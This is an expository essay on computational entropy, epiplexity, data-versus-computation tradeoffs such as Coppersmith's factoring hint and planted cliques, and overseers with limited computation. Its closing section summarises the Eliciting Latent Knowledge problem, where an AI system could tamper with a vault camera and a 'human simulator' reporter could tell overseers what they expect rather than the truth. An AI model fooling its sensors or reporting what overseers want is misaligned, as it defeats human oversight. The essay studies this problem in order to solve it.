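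In 1982, Andrew Yao proposed a computational entropy based on compression. Roughly, data have k bits of Yao entropy if no efficient pair of programs can compress them to noticeably fewer than k bits and then restore them. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby later defined pseudoentropy. Data have at least k bits of pseudoentropy if there is a distribution with at least k bits of Shannon entropy that no efficient test can distinguish from the data.

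High pseudoentropy implies high Yao entropy, because a compressor that worked on the data but failed on the high-entropy look-alike distribution could be used to tell the two apart. But data can resist compression without resembling anything of high entropy. *Conditional Computational Entropy, or Toward Separating Pseudoentropy from Compressibility* (Hsiao, Lu and Reyzin, 2007) separates the two measures for an observer who also has some correlated information. Entropy can therefore be defined for observers with limited computation in more than one way, and the choice of definition can change the measured entropy.

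### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that researchers can estimate from samples. They start with a set V of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. Each rule f takes the data X and gives a probability for every possible value of Y. The V-entropy is the average surprise under the best available rule:

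H_V(Y|X) = the lowest value of E[−log₂ f(Y|X)] for any rule f in V.

The V-information that X provides about Y is the drop in V-entropy when the observer receives X, or H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X). The set V must include rules that ignore X, so receiving X never makes the observer worse off. If V contains every possible rule, the V-entropy equals the Shannon entropy.

Let X be two fair coin tosses, and let Y be whether they match. The tosses determine Y, so H(Y|X) is zero. But if every rule in V can read only one toss, the observer can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half. The V-entropy is then 1 bit, and the tosses provide no V-information. If someone replaces the first toss with the word "same" or "different", whichever is correct, a rule that reads only that word predicts Y perfectly, so the V-information rises from 0 to 1 bit.

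Shannon information cannot rise in this way because, by the data processing inequality, no processing of X can increase its Shannon information about Y. Xu and colleagues think this property suits communication channels but not machine learning. In their example, an RSA message, decryption adds no Shannon information, as with the RSA log, but makes the message far more useful for prediction. V-information is also asymmetric. If h is a one-way function, X provides a great deal of usable information about h(X), but h(X) provides very little about X.

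### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

V-entropy and pseudoentropy measure only what remains unpredictable. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) also measures what an observer can learn. It adds that V-entropy limits the time spent applying a rule but not the time spent finding one.

Their definition uses a two-part code. Imagine sending data X to someone by first sending a program that gives a probability to every possible string, and then sending the data in a code based on those probabilities. In this code, a string with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. The best program, P*, is the one that minimizes

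|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits. The second term is the average number of bits needed for the data once the receiver has the program, with the average taken over X. The choice is limited to programs that, within T steps, can calculate the probability of any given string and can also draw random samples. The two parts of the minimum are

- epiplexity, S_T(X) = |P*|, the amount of structure that the program describes
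- time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], the amount that still looks random.

A coin with a 90% chance of landing heads is tossed a million times. A program that treats all strings as equally likely is very short but needs 1,000,000 bits to encode the results. A slightly longer program that specifies the 90% chance needs only about 469,000 bits, and this saving is much larger than the program's extra length. The time-bounded entropy is therefore about 469,000 bits, and the epiplexity is the length of that short program. A million fair tosses have even less structure, and an alternating string of zeros and ones has low time-bounded entropy and low epiplexity.

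### Stretching 128 bits to a million

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a long string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. Such generators exist if one-way functions do. Suppose such a generator stretches a 128-bit seed to a million bits.

There are 2¹²⁸ possible seeds, so if they all give different outputs, the Shannon entropy of the output is exactly 128 bits. With unlimited computation, an observer who had seen the first few hundred bits could try every seed and predict the rest. At a billion billion seeds a second, trying them all would take around ten trillion years.

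Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a polynomial-time observer, the time-bounded entropy of a pseudorandom generator's n-bit output is more than n − 2 − nε, where ε is the largest advantage any efficient test can achieve in distinguishing the output from random bits. For a million-bit output and an ε of one in a billion, the entropy is more than 999,997 bits. The epiplexity is at most a constant plus nε, so the observer has almost nothing to learn. The theorem concerns seeds of growing length. For a 128-bit seed, the figures apply to observers whose computing budgets are far too small to break the generator.

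The proof uses a good predictor to test whether a string is random. Suppose an efficient program could encode the generator's output in noticeably fewer than a million bits. A tester could run this program on any string and check whether it saved at least ten bits. Because probabilities add up to at most 1, at most one string in 1,024 can get a code that short, so truly random strings would rarely pass. The generator's output can pass only slightly more often, since otherwise the test would distinguish it from random strings. The same reasoning holds for savings of one bit, two bits and so on, and adding up the probabilities of these savings gives an average saving of at most about one bit.

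The seed has to be random for this to work. If the generator always used the same seed, a program with those 128 bits written into it would reproduce the output, and the total would fall to little more than 128 bits plus the length of the generator. The definition counts this program even if nobody could find it. Finzi and colleagues include training time when they estimate the measures with neural networks, but the formal minimum covers every program that is short and fast enough. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) accordingly describes epiplexity as a static quantity that does not depend on how learning is carried out. A real overseer may perform much worse than the best program that fits its budget.

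### Two theorems about computation and order

Running the generator is deterministic, and no deterministic step can increase Shannon entropy. But it does increase time-bounded entropy, from about 128 bits for the seed to nearly a million for the output. Finzi and colleagues show that for a k-bit seed and an n-bit output, the increase is more than n − k − nε − c, where c is a constant. In the example, n − k is 999,872.

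The increase depends on the generator being hard to reverse. If the observer has time to run a short program that undoes a function, applying the function adds at most about that program's length to the total of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy. Computation can also create structure. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned chess without human games. Its networks have tens of millions of parameters, although the rules take up only a few hundred bytes. Finzi and colleagues attribute the information in those networks to the computation itself.

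A second theorem concerns the order of prediction. Let f be a one-way permutation, a one-way function that rearranges all n-bit strings. Let X be a random n-bit string, and let Y be f(X). By Shannon's measure, X and Y together contain n bits of information, whichever is predicted first.

A polynomial-time observer needs about n bits to encode X, and then almost none to encode Y, because it can compute Y from X. In the other order, it also needs about n bits for Y, which is just as random as X, but X is still hard to predict from Y. If encoding X given Y took only 10 bits on average, a single guess drawn from the observer's probabilities would be right with probability at least 1/1,024, and for long enough strings this would contradict the assumption that f is one-way. The second order therefore takes more bits in total, and the difference eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n. This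 guarantee is modest, since log₂ n is only 11 when n is 2,048, although the true gap may be far larger.

Finzi and colleagues show that an efficient predictor that does well in the easy order must violate Bayes's theorem for some strings, because the probability it assigns to a pair of strings depends on which comes first. An observer with limited computation therefore cannot simply be an ideal Bayesian with less data.

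### Cellular automata

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate both quantities by training neural networks. A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss, where the loss is the number of bits the network needs per item. A large area means the network kept improving and so learned a lot from the data. A stricter method trains a student network on samples from a teacher and counts the bits needed to convey those samples to someone who has the student. The rough estimate is usually several times larger, but the two tend to rank datasets similarly. According to *Compositional Objectives* (2026), neither method naturally gives a low-compute signal for guiding training from one batch to the next.

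One experiment used elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells, valued 0 or 1, that all change together by a fixed rule. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 rules. Under rule 15, a cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. Under rule 54, a cell flips if either neighbour is 1. Under rule 30, a cell takes its left neighbour's value if the cell and its right neighbour are both 0, and otherwise takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value.

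Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict what a row of 64 cells would become after 48 steps. They estimated the two quantities for 100 million tokens of output. The starting row determines the later row, so the conditional Shannon entropy is zero for all three rules.

With rule 15, the networks soon predicted the output perfectly, and both time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were low. This makes sense because 48 steps flip each value an even number of times, so they only shift the row sideways. With rule 30, the networks made no progress, so time-bounded entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was almost zero. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, and the networks found a lot of structure but left a fair amount of apparent randomness.

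The rule 30 result shows what these networks could learn, which is less than their computing budget allows. Someone who knows the rule can calculate a row with 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates, far less work than training even a small network. Under the formal definition, a short program that does this would bring the time-bounded entropy close to zero. The networks, however, had to infer the rule from examples and predict the last row without writing out the intermediate steps. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) makes the related point that epiplexity in simulated markets can collapse once the learner receives the simulator's code.

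Finzi and colleagues also used rule 30 to test the effect of prediction order. They ran it for only 8 steps, because researchers believe it is easy to run forwards and hard to run backwards. A transformer that predicted forwards reached the Shannon entropy, but one that predicted backwards stayed above it.

### Chess games in two orders

In a more natural example, Finzi and colleagues wrote out chess games from the website Lichess in two ways, one with the moves followed by the final position and the other with the final position followed by the moves. Both versions contain the same information by Shannon's measure. In the first, a simple procedure computes the position from the moves. In the second, a network that predicts the moves has to infer how the game could have reached that position.

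They trained networks of 1 million to 160 million parameters on up to about 5 billion tokens. Putting the position first raised both time-bounded entropy and epiplexity, so the games were harder to predict but had more for the network to learn. The difference disappeared with small computing budgets, probably because the networks learned only surface patterns common to both versions.

They then gave a 10-million-parameter network from each group 50,000 further training examples for each of two new tasks. The networks did about equally well at chess puzzles, but the one that had seen positions first was clearly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much. This fits the idea that the harder order forced it to represent the board in more detail. But two tasks are little evidence for a general rule, and Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure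 will help with any particular task.

### One quantity or two

For a single observer with a fixed budget, these measures do not distinguish uncertainty due to missing information from uncertainty due to limited computation. The observer who can read only one of two coin tosses has 1 bit of V-entropy about whether they match, and would also have 1 bit about a toss sealed in an envelope. *Pseudoentropy* (Skorski, 2018) describes uncertainty as relative to both computational resources and prior knowledge. H_T(Y|D) likewise combines the effects of the overseer's data D and budget T in one number, so the informational and computational gaps cannot be separated from that number alone.

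A larger computation budget also moves the boundary between noise and structure, usually by turning some apparent noise into structure. Using published figures for how language models improve with scale, Finzi and colleagues estimate that at small budgets epiplexity grows as the budget T to the power 0.19, so ten times the computation gives about 55% more epiplexity.

More computation can also reduce the amount of structure an observer finds in data. In another experiment with rule 54, this time over 64 steps, some networks predicted the last row directly. Their epiplexity kept rising as their compute budgets grew, probably because they learned to recognize recurring patterns and how these collide. Other networks wrote out every fourth row along the way. Above a certain budget, their predictions suddenly improved and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned to apply the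 simple rule itself. The same data can therefore look random, intricate or simple, depending on the observer.

We can still distinguish missing data from missing computation by comparing the limited observer with an unlimited one. H_T(Y|D) is never below H(Y|D). The difference between them is the uncertainty due to limited computation, and the rest, H(Y|D), is due to missing data. Removing the simulator's time limit separated the two parts of knowledge complexity in the same way.

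| What the overseer has to predict | Bits, with unlimited computation | Bits, with polynomial time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number from 1 to 8 in a sealed envelope | 3 | About 3 | About 0 |
| A million coin tosses | 1,000,000 | About 1,000,000 | About 0 |
| A million bits from a generator with an unknown 128-bit seed | 128 | About 1,000,000 | About 999,870 |
| The same million bits, with the seed known | 0 | About 0 | About 0 |

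*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies such a comparison to the internal representations of learning systems. A representation that encodes a quantity in a highly nonlinear form may contain a lot of Shannon information about that quantity but little that a simple predictor can use. According to *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), the difference between what data contain and what an observer can extract is fundamental for limited observers.

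The objection holds by definition, but the overseer may be unable to make the comparison. A polynomial-time overseer cannot tell the table's second row from its third, by the definition of a pseudorandom generator. The overseer therefore cannot classify the gap from the bits alone, though someone who knows how the bits were produced can.

An overseer can at least try using more computation on the same data. If the answer becomes more predictable, some of the gap was computational. Otherwise, the overseer may lack data or may still need more computation. In the rule 54 experiment, for example, the networks that wrote out intermediate rows had no advantage until they reached the threshold.

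The sizes of the two parts are also a poor guide to what would help the overseer. Only 128 of the generator's million bits count as missing data, yet an overseer given the seed could compute all million in moments. An overseer with unlimited computation but no seed would still be missing 128 bits.

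## When data can replace computation and computation can replace data

An observer who lacks a generator's 128-bit seed can either get it from someone or, with enough time, search for it. Data and computation can replace each other in this case, but each missing bit doubles the computation needed. Other problems require much less extra computation for each missing bit, and in some, neither data nor computation can replace the other.

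### Search with and without a check

Suppose an overseer needs a password that someone picked at random from 2⁴⁰ possibilities, and a server has stored a 256-bit hash of it. At a billion guesses a second, the overseer can hash every candidate and compare it with the stored hash in about 18 minutes. With 2⁵⁰ possibilities, the search would take up to 13 days, and with 2⁶⁰, up to 37 years.

The number on the slip in the envelope is only 3 bits long, so anyone can list all eight candidates. But the overseer has nothing to check them against and can't tell which one is right. If the same number also opened a padlock within reach, the overseer could find it in at most eight tries. The padlock would confirm the right guess, as the hash does, but each try would be a small measurement rather than a computation.

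The amount of checking data a search needs depends roughly on the number of candidates. A check of c bits passes a wrong candidate with probability about 2⁻ᶜ, so a search through 2ᵏ candidates leaves about 2ᵏ⁻ᶜ wrong ones. For the 40-bit password and the 256-bit hash, that is 2⁻²¹⁶, so almost certainly only the password passes. If the server had stored only an 8-bit checksum, about 4 billion wrong candidates would pass, and the overseer would still lack 32 bits of information about the password.

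The hash already determined the password, so the overseer was not missing any information. A search can reduce the overseer's time-bounded entropy to the Shannon entropy H(Y|D), but no lower. Computation can therefore replace a piece of data only if the overseer's other data already determine it.

### Hidden cells in an automaton

Finzi and colleagues measured how demanding this kind of search is for a neural network. They took random rows of 32 cells, ran rule 30 for 4 steps, and removed the first h cells of the starting row. They then trained a language model to predict the later row, cell by cell, from the remaining starting cells.

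Even a perfect predictor needs h bits for this, because the hidden cells are random and can be inferred only from the later row. The network's loss settled at h bits, but the computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h. This is consistent with a strategy of running all 2ʰ possible starting rows forward and dropping those that disagree with each new cell.

In 4 steps, a cell can affect cells up to 4 places away on either side, so 4 hidden cells can affect 12 cells of the later row. A predictor that treated each of those cells as a coin toss would need 12 bits. With the extra computation, it needs only the 4 bits that are missing, because the other 8 only look random.

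The 2ᵏ figure applies to blind search, however, and knowing a problem's structure can greatly reduce the computation needed. Under rule 30, a cell either copies its left neighbour or takes the opposite value, depending on itself and its right neighbour. Someone who has the whole later row can therefore start from the visible cells on the right and work out the unknown ones leftwards, one row at a time. For ten hidden cells, this takes 52 small steps, while blind search has 1,024 candidates to run. The networks, by contrast, had to predict each cell before they saw the rest, and they had to find a method through training.

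In a second experiment, Finzi and colleagues hid part of a table that gave, for each of eight symbols, the probability of each symbol coming next. The networks also received a sequence of 512 symbols generated from the full table. Each symbol occurs about 64 times in such a sequence, so a network can estimate the missing entries by counting which symbols follow which. The networks learned to do this, and their loss matched the theoretical level for a predictor that combines the visible entries with such estimates. Here the overseer's other data replaced the missing data, and this took little computation.

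### Half of a prime factor

A hint can also shorten a computation. In *Finding a Small Root of a Bivariate Integer Equation*, Coppersmith (1996) proved that anyone can factor a product of two primes in polynomial time if they know enough of the leading bits of one prime. A quarter as many bits as the product has is enough. For a 2,048-bit product of two 1,024-bit primes, that means the top 512 bits of one prime. Trying every possibility for the other 512 bits would take about 10¹⁵⁴ attempts.

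The method can be seen in miniature with 8,633, the product of 89 and 97. Suppose the hint is that one prime is in the eighties. Division then puts the other near 100, so the primes are 80 + x and 100 + y, where x and y are small whole numbers and

(80 + x)(100 + y) = 8,633, or 100x + 80y + xy = 633.

The solution is x = 9 and y = −3. With large numbers, one equation in two unknowns is not enough to find it, so Coppersmith generates more equations by multiplying the first by powers of x and y. He treats each product of powers as a separate unknown, and the possible values form a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Because x and y are small, the point for the true solution lies unusually close to the origin. A standard procedure for finding such points then yields a second, independent equation, and ordinary algebra solves the two equations together.

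The overseer can use data in place of computation here, or computation in place of data. If the hint is 20 bits too short, the overseer can try the million or so possible completions and multiply to confirm the right one. Coppersmith uses a similar small search for the last few bits in his proof.

The number of bits needed also depends on which mathematical methods are known. An earlier method by Rivest and Shamir needed 683 bits, a third of N's length. Coppersmith mentions a method by Maurer in which the helper answers yes-or-no questions of any kind. The number of questions can then be a small chosen fraction of N's length, with some chance of failure. If that fraction were 5%, the method would need about 102 questions. The answer to a well-chosen question can therefore save more computation than a bit of the prime itself.

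These results lower the earlier upper bound on the knowledge Alice conveys by sending Bob the factors. Coppersmith's method halves it, from about 1,024 bits to 512, because Bob can compute the rest. According to Feng, Nitaj and Pan, the bottom half of a prime works as well as the top half. Bernstein and colleagues used Coppersmith's method in practice in 2013 to factor 184 RSA keys from government-issued smart cards.

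The person who supplies the 512 bits doesn't need to have factored anything, because whoever made the key chose the primes first and then multiplied them.

### Advice and labelled examples

Complexity theorists call a hint for a whole family of problems "advice". Advice may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself, much like the note written in advance in the hint measure of knowledge. The class P/poly, which Karp and Lipton introduced, contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time with advice of polynomial length.

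Training examples are a restricted form of advice. *Power of data in quantum machine learning* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2020) defines a class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time if it receives a polynomial number of correctly labelled examples. An efficient program must choose the examples, and the computer must answer correctly with probability at least two thirds for every input.

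In a simplified version of one of their examples, the task is to say whether a number is even, but the answers "yes" and "no" are swapped for numbers of certain lengths. No program can decide which lengths these are, so the problem is unsolvable without data. One labelled example is enough for all numbers of the same length. The computer works out whether the example is even and compares the answer with the label. This shows whether the answers are swapped for that length, which is the one bit it could not compute. It can then easily compute the answer for any other number of that length.

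Huang and colleagues also show that anything a computer can do with training examples, it can also do with advice. For inputs of n bits, they run the computer with 18n independent training sets and take a majority vote. The vote is wrong for any given input with probability at most e⁻ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ inputs, so the chance that it is wrong for at least one of them is at most (2/e)ⁿ, which is about 5 in 10¹⁴ when n is 100. Some collection of training sets and random choices must therefore work for every input, and that collection can be given to the computer as advice.

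*On classical advice, sampling advice and complexity assumptions for learning separations* (Pérez-Guijarro, 2024) proves that examples are strictly weaker than advice. The result requires that an efficient program choose the examples. If the adviser can choose how often each input appears, those frequencies can encode any message. The recipient can probably decode a message of q bits from 1,200q³ examples without looking at the labels. An overseer whose examples come from an interested party may therefore receive much more information than the labels contain.

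Labels that an ordinary computer could have produced in polynomial time add nothing to this class, since the recipient could have produced them too. In practice they can still save an overseer time, because the class ignores differences between polynomials. Huang and colleagues take an example of data that do add something from quantum physics. A quantum device takes a list of p numbers and returns a measurement that is generally hard for an ordinary computer to calculate. But the result is always a quadratic function of the inputs, with p² coefficients that an ordinary computer can learn from examples. With N examples, the average error is at most a constant times p/√N. If p is 100, a million examples bring p/√N down to 0.1.

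Advice also has limits. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, 2026) discusses long lists of equations with a few unknowns in each. The task is to tell whether the right-hand sides come from a hidden solution with occasional errors or are random. Useful advice would be a set of equations whose left-hand sides cancel when added, as a + b, b + c and a + c do when only odd and even matter. If there is a hidden solution, the right-hand sides of those equations also cancel, unless errors prevent it.

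With an error rate of 1%, a set of 20 equations is free of errors 82% of the time, so the test works. If the smallest cancelling set has 2,000 equations, the chance that it is free of errors falls to about 2 in a billion. Ghosal and colleagues know of no attack that works when errors are this common relative to the size of the set, even if the attacker has unlimited time to study the left-hand sides beforehand.

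### More examples, less time

More examples can also save computation when the overseer already has enough to determine the answer. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2013), in *More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors*, studied a learning problem with n possible features, of which at most three are active in any example. For instance, each example could be a search query of up to three words, labeled by whether the user clicked on an advertisement. A rule gives each word a weight and predicts a click if the total weight of the query's words is high enough. The goal is an error rate at most ε above that of the best such rule.

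With unlimited computation, about n/ε² examples are enough, where n is the number of words. Daniely and colleagues give a polynomial-time method that uses about n²/ε². For 10,000 words and an ε of 0.1, the first number is a million and the second is ten billion, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With about n³/ε² examples, a very simple method works, in which the learner records the most common label for every combination of words and looks it up.

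Daniely and colleagues also give evidence that no fast method can learn from n/ε² examples. Their argument uses logical formulas made of many small clauses, each with three variables. If the clauses are random and there are enough of them, no assignment of true and false satisfies them all, but it seems hard for a fast algorithm to certify this. They turn each clause into two labelled examples, and each assignment into a set of weights that predicts both labels correctly exactly when the assignment satisfies the clause. A good learner would then succeed on a formula that is almost satisfiable and fail on a random one, where it would have too few examples to do well by memorizing clauses. A fast learner would therefore provide a fast way to tell the two kinds of formula apart, contradicting an assumption that Feige proposed in 2002.

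Such assumptions can fail. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity blog, November 2026), Lance Fortnow mentions an algorithm that refutes the exponential time hypothesis, the assumption that the hardest formulas with three variables per clause take exponential time to solve. He expects the algorithm will never beat existing methods in practice. Feige's assumption concerns random formulas and polynomial time, so a faster algorithm that still takes longer than polynomial time does not contradict it.

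### A clique hidden among a million people

*Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) describes many problems in which a signal is strong enough to find in principle but too weak for any known fast method to find. This is called a statistical–computational gap, and the planted clique problem is a standard example. In a group of a million people, a coin toss for each pair decides whether they know each other. Someone then picks k people at random and introduces them all to one another, forming a clique, a group in which everyone knows everyone. The task is to find the clique, or at least to tell whether anyone planted one.

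In a network of a million people, the largest clique that arises by chance probably has 33 members. The formula for n people, 2 log₂ n, gives about 40, but it becomes accurate only for enormous n. The expected number of chance cliques of 40 is about 2 × 10⁻⁴³, so a planted clique of 40 is practically certain to be the only one of its size, and a search with unlimited computation would find it. But even a search that builds groups one person at a time, and drops any group containing two strangers, would have to go through about 4 × 10⁴⁶ groups of 16.

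In a network of n = 1,000,000 people, known fast methods need a clique of roughly √n, or 1,000 people. Counting acquaintances suggests why. Each person knows about 500,000 others, with a standard deviation of 500. Joining a clique of k people adds about k/2 acquaintances, since each member already knew about half of the others. In a clique of 40, the extra 20 acquaintances are too few to distinguish from ordinary variation. In a clique of 1,000, the extra 500 equal one standard deviation, and a method that combines evidence from many people can detect the pattern. Every member would stand out individually only in a clique of around 10,000.

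As k grows, the same problem therefore changes from an informational gap to a computational one. When k is well below 40, the network does not contain enough information to tell whether anyone planted a clique. From about 40 to somewhere near 1,000, the gap is computational, and above that a fast method closes it.

The best earlier method with a running time of about n² needed a clique of at least 0.61√n people, or 607 out of a million. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, lower this to 332 people with a method that takes about n^2.37 steps, and they can find smaller cliques with more time.

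| Size of the clique among a million people | Best earlier running time | Running time for Kunisky and Mao |
|---|---|---|
| 607 | n^2.00 | n^2.00 |
| 332 | n^3.00 | n^2.37 |
| 215 | n^3.50 | n^2.79 |
| 107 | n^4.50 | n^3.72 |
| 76 | n^5.00 | n^4.20 |

These results hold for very large n and leave out constants, so the sizes for a million people are only a guide. Near the bottom of the table, halving the clique's size raises the exponent by almost 1, which multiplies the work by several hundred thousand.

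One way to find smaller cliques is to guess a few members and then search only the people who know all of them. Each correct guess removes about half of the outsiders but only one member of the clique. A hint of about 240 bits can replace the guessing by naming 12 members of a clique of 40. About 244 outsiders know all 12, as do the other 28 members, which leaves about 272 people to search. The square root of 272 is between 16 and 17, so a clique of 28 is now large enough for the fast methods.

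The threshold is still of order √n, and Kunisky and Mao improve only the constant factor. Under the planted clique conjecture, no polynomial-time method can reliably detect cliques of size n^(1/2−ε) or less, for any fixed ε between 0 and 1/2. In November 2026, Ghosal and colleagues relied on a version of this conjecture for a new public-key encryption scheme.

Proving the conjecture would also prove that P is different from NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Checking a proposed clique of 40 takes only 780 look-ups, so if P equalled NP, finding one would also be feasible. P versus NP was still open on December 3, 2026, when Fortnow used a similar example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Nobody knows a way to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another that is much faster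 than trying every group.

Most of the evidence for the conjecture comes from limited kinds of algorithm. Wein surveys one kind, low-degree polynomials, which are tests built from counts of small patterns such as triangles. These tests provably fail when the clique is much smaller than √n. A more general conjecture was that when they fail on a suitably symmetric and noisy problem, every fast algorithm fails.

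*The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted a version of the low-degree conjecture for slower algorithms, and *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) refuted the polynomial-time version. Mao constructs networks in which every small set of links looks exactly like coin tosses, yet a matrix calculation quickly reveals a pattern, even after a small share of the links are redrawn at random. Nobody has found the algebraic structure behind this example in a planted clique, so the known thresholds stand. But the failure of low-degree tests is now weaker evidence that all fast methods fail.

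### Where the exchange stops

An overseer can compute a missing fact if its other data rule out the alternatives and it has enough computing power for the search or a shortcut. The sealed envelope fails the first condition because nothing rules out other contents. Factoring a 2,048-bit number fails the second because no known method of finding the primes is fast enough.

Data can replace computation only if the result already exists somewhere. A stronger computer may have worked it out, a physical system such as the quantum device may produce it, or someone may have built the problem from its solution, as the maker of an RSA key does. When a mathematical question is still open, nobody has a hint that is known to be right.

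The data must also be short enough to use. For one yes-or-no question, a single bit is enough, because that bit can be the answer. A whole family of questions may need far more, as Alice's lookup table did under the hint measure. For NP-complete problems, such as finding the largest clique in an arbitrary network, Karp and Lipton showed that advice of polynomial length is not enough to solve them in polynomial time unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

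A hint from an untrusted system may also be false. False bits of a prime will not lead to a correct factorization, and false names will not lead to a clique of 40, so the overseer loses only the time spent trying them. But a false "yes" about a chess position or an untested protein may look exactly like a true one.

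## What a trained model knows and what it would cost to work it out

An overseer who cannot check an AI system's answer may still have the system itself. A developer, for example, has a copy of the model and often its training data. If the model's predictions depend on some fact, the developer must in some sense already have that fact. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report such facts, using an imaginary example about protecting a diamond.

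### A diamond and a camera

The diamond is in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and anti-theft machinery. People can watch the room through a camera but don't know how to operate the machinery, so an AI system operates it for them. Its core is the predictor, a trained model that takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage looks best to people.

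In some of these sequences the diamond stays safe, while in others a robber takes it and leaves a fake or puts a picture in front of the camera, so the footage looks just as good. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, the predictor must represent the tampering in some way. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a reporter, a second output of the same model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

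The obvious way to train the reporter is on easy cases, where a weak AI system operates the vault and people can follow everything that happens and supply the right answers. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, for example, the translator searches those points for the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions, and gives that answer. The two agree whenever people understand what happened, but disagree when tampering fools them. If people's answers contain mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces them.

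People in this example see everything the predictor receives, as well as the footage it predicts. The predictor's advantage is its model of how the building behaves, which it learned from records of past actions. If people also have those records, they have all the data the predictor has, and their disadvantage is computational. Even the predictor, though, may not have enough data to tell whether the diamond is really there.

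### Three ways to improve the overseer

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" looks for a conceivable situation in which the reporter would give a wrong answer even though the predictor has the right one. In most of these situations, both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which and probabilities for each variable given the ones it depends on. Real models are messier, but a method that works for every possible predictor has to work for this one.

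The builder's first idea for better labels is to use a person with inside information. A human operator runs the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then records what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. Like the maker of an RSA key, who chooses the factors, the operator knows the answer without having to search for it. An observer who thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer therefore gets the answer wrong, and training penalizes it.

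The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter matches the operator's labels whenever the predictor has detected the trick. But it would fail if the AI system later corrupted the camera's memory by exploiting a property of transistors unknown to any human.

The builder then tries to extend human knowledge with AI assistants that help people do science. Researchers have proposed several ways to make such assistants trustworthy, including debate and iterated amplification, which breaks a hard task into parts small enough for people to judge. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work. Their counterexample is that "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters by small amounts to reduce its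 errors. Scientists revise their picture of the world in steps that they understand, but gradient descent is not restricted to such steps, so there is no particular reason why the two should reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. Assistants that could explain everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation to train than the predictor. With less computation, training could still produce a reporter that simulates the best-informed people possible with that amount, and it would miss any tampering that those people could not understand.

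Christiano and colleagues compare this with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. They find it very plausible that a model able to explain why a protein folds as it does would cost much more to train than a more powerful AlphaFold that only makes predictions. Biologists might then know only that their networks predict very well. An overseer who has to judge whether a newly designed protein will bind would be in much the same position if the AI system gave no reason for its prediction.

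In the third proposal, people adopt whatever gradient descent finds, through a method called imitative generalization. The method searches for the change to the human Bayes net that lets people predict the footage best, and penalizes changes that people consider improbable. A person who adopted the result could operate the vault and label what happened. The breaker answers that the best Bayes net may have no variables for diamonds or robbers. A person using it could predict every pixel without being able to tell which part of the calculation corresponded to the diamond.

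Christiano and colleagues liken this to receiving the program that runs our universe from the aliens who wrote it. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the program's rules themselves, but with the program they might locate themselves in it within a few years. The overseer's computational gap would then be much smaller than the original one. But Christiano and colleagues could not describe a general way to recognize the right correspondence between a program and the world, whatever program people received.

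Christiano and colleagues also tried to penalize the human simulator for the way it works, for example by training against reporters that use a lot of computation. The translator can reuse the predictor's reasoning, whereas the simulator has to work out from the footage what a person would believe. However, if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, translating them may take more computation than simulating a person. Harder training cases would help only if they were hard for the simulator and easy for the translator. An encrypted message might defeat both, because the predictor could not read it either. Christiano and colleagues considered this counterexample more hopeful than the earlier ones and left open whether a clever choice of training cases could overcome it. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps 50%.

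### The price of what people could derive

The argument about science depends on a condition that Christiano and colleagues call competitiveness. Training the model to answer questions must take only slightly more computation than training the ordinary model, and the result must run about as fast and predict about as well. Otherwise, a developer could skip the safeguard to get a better system or to train one with less computation, and someone would probably do so. Without this condition, the assistants could keep doing science until people caught up with the predictor, which would remove this counterexample but not necessarily every other one.

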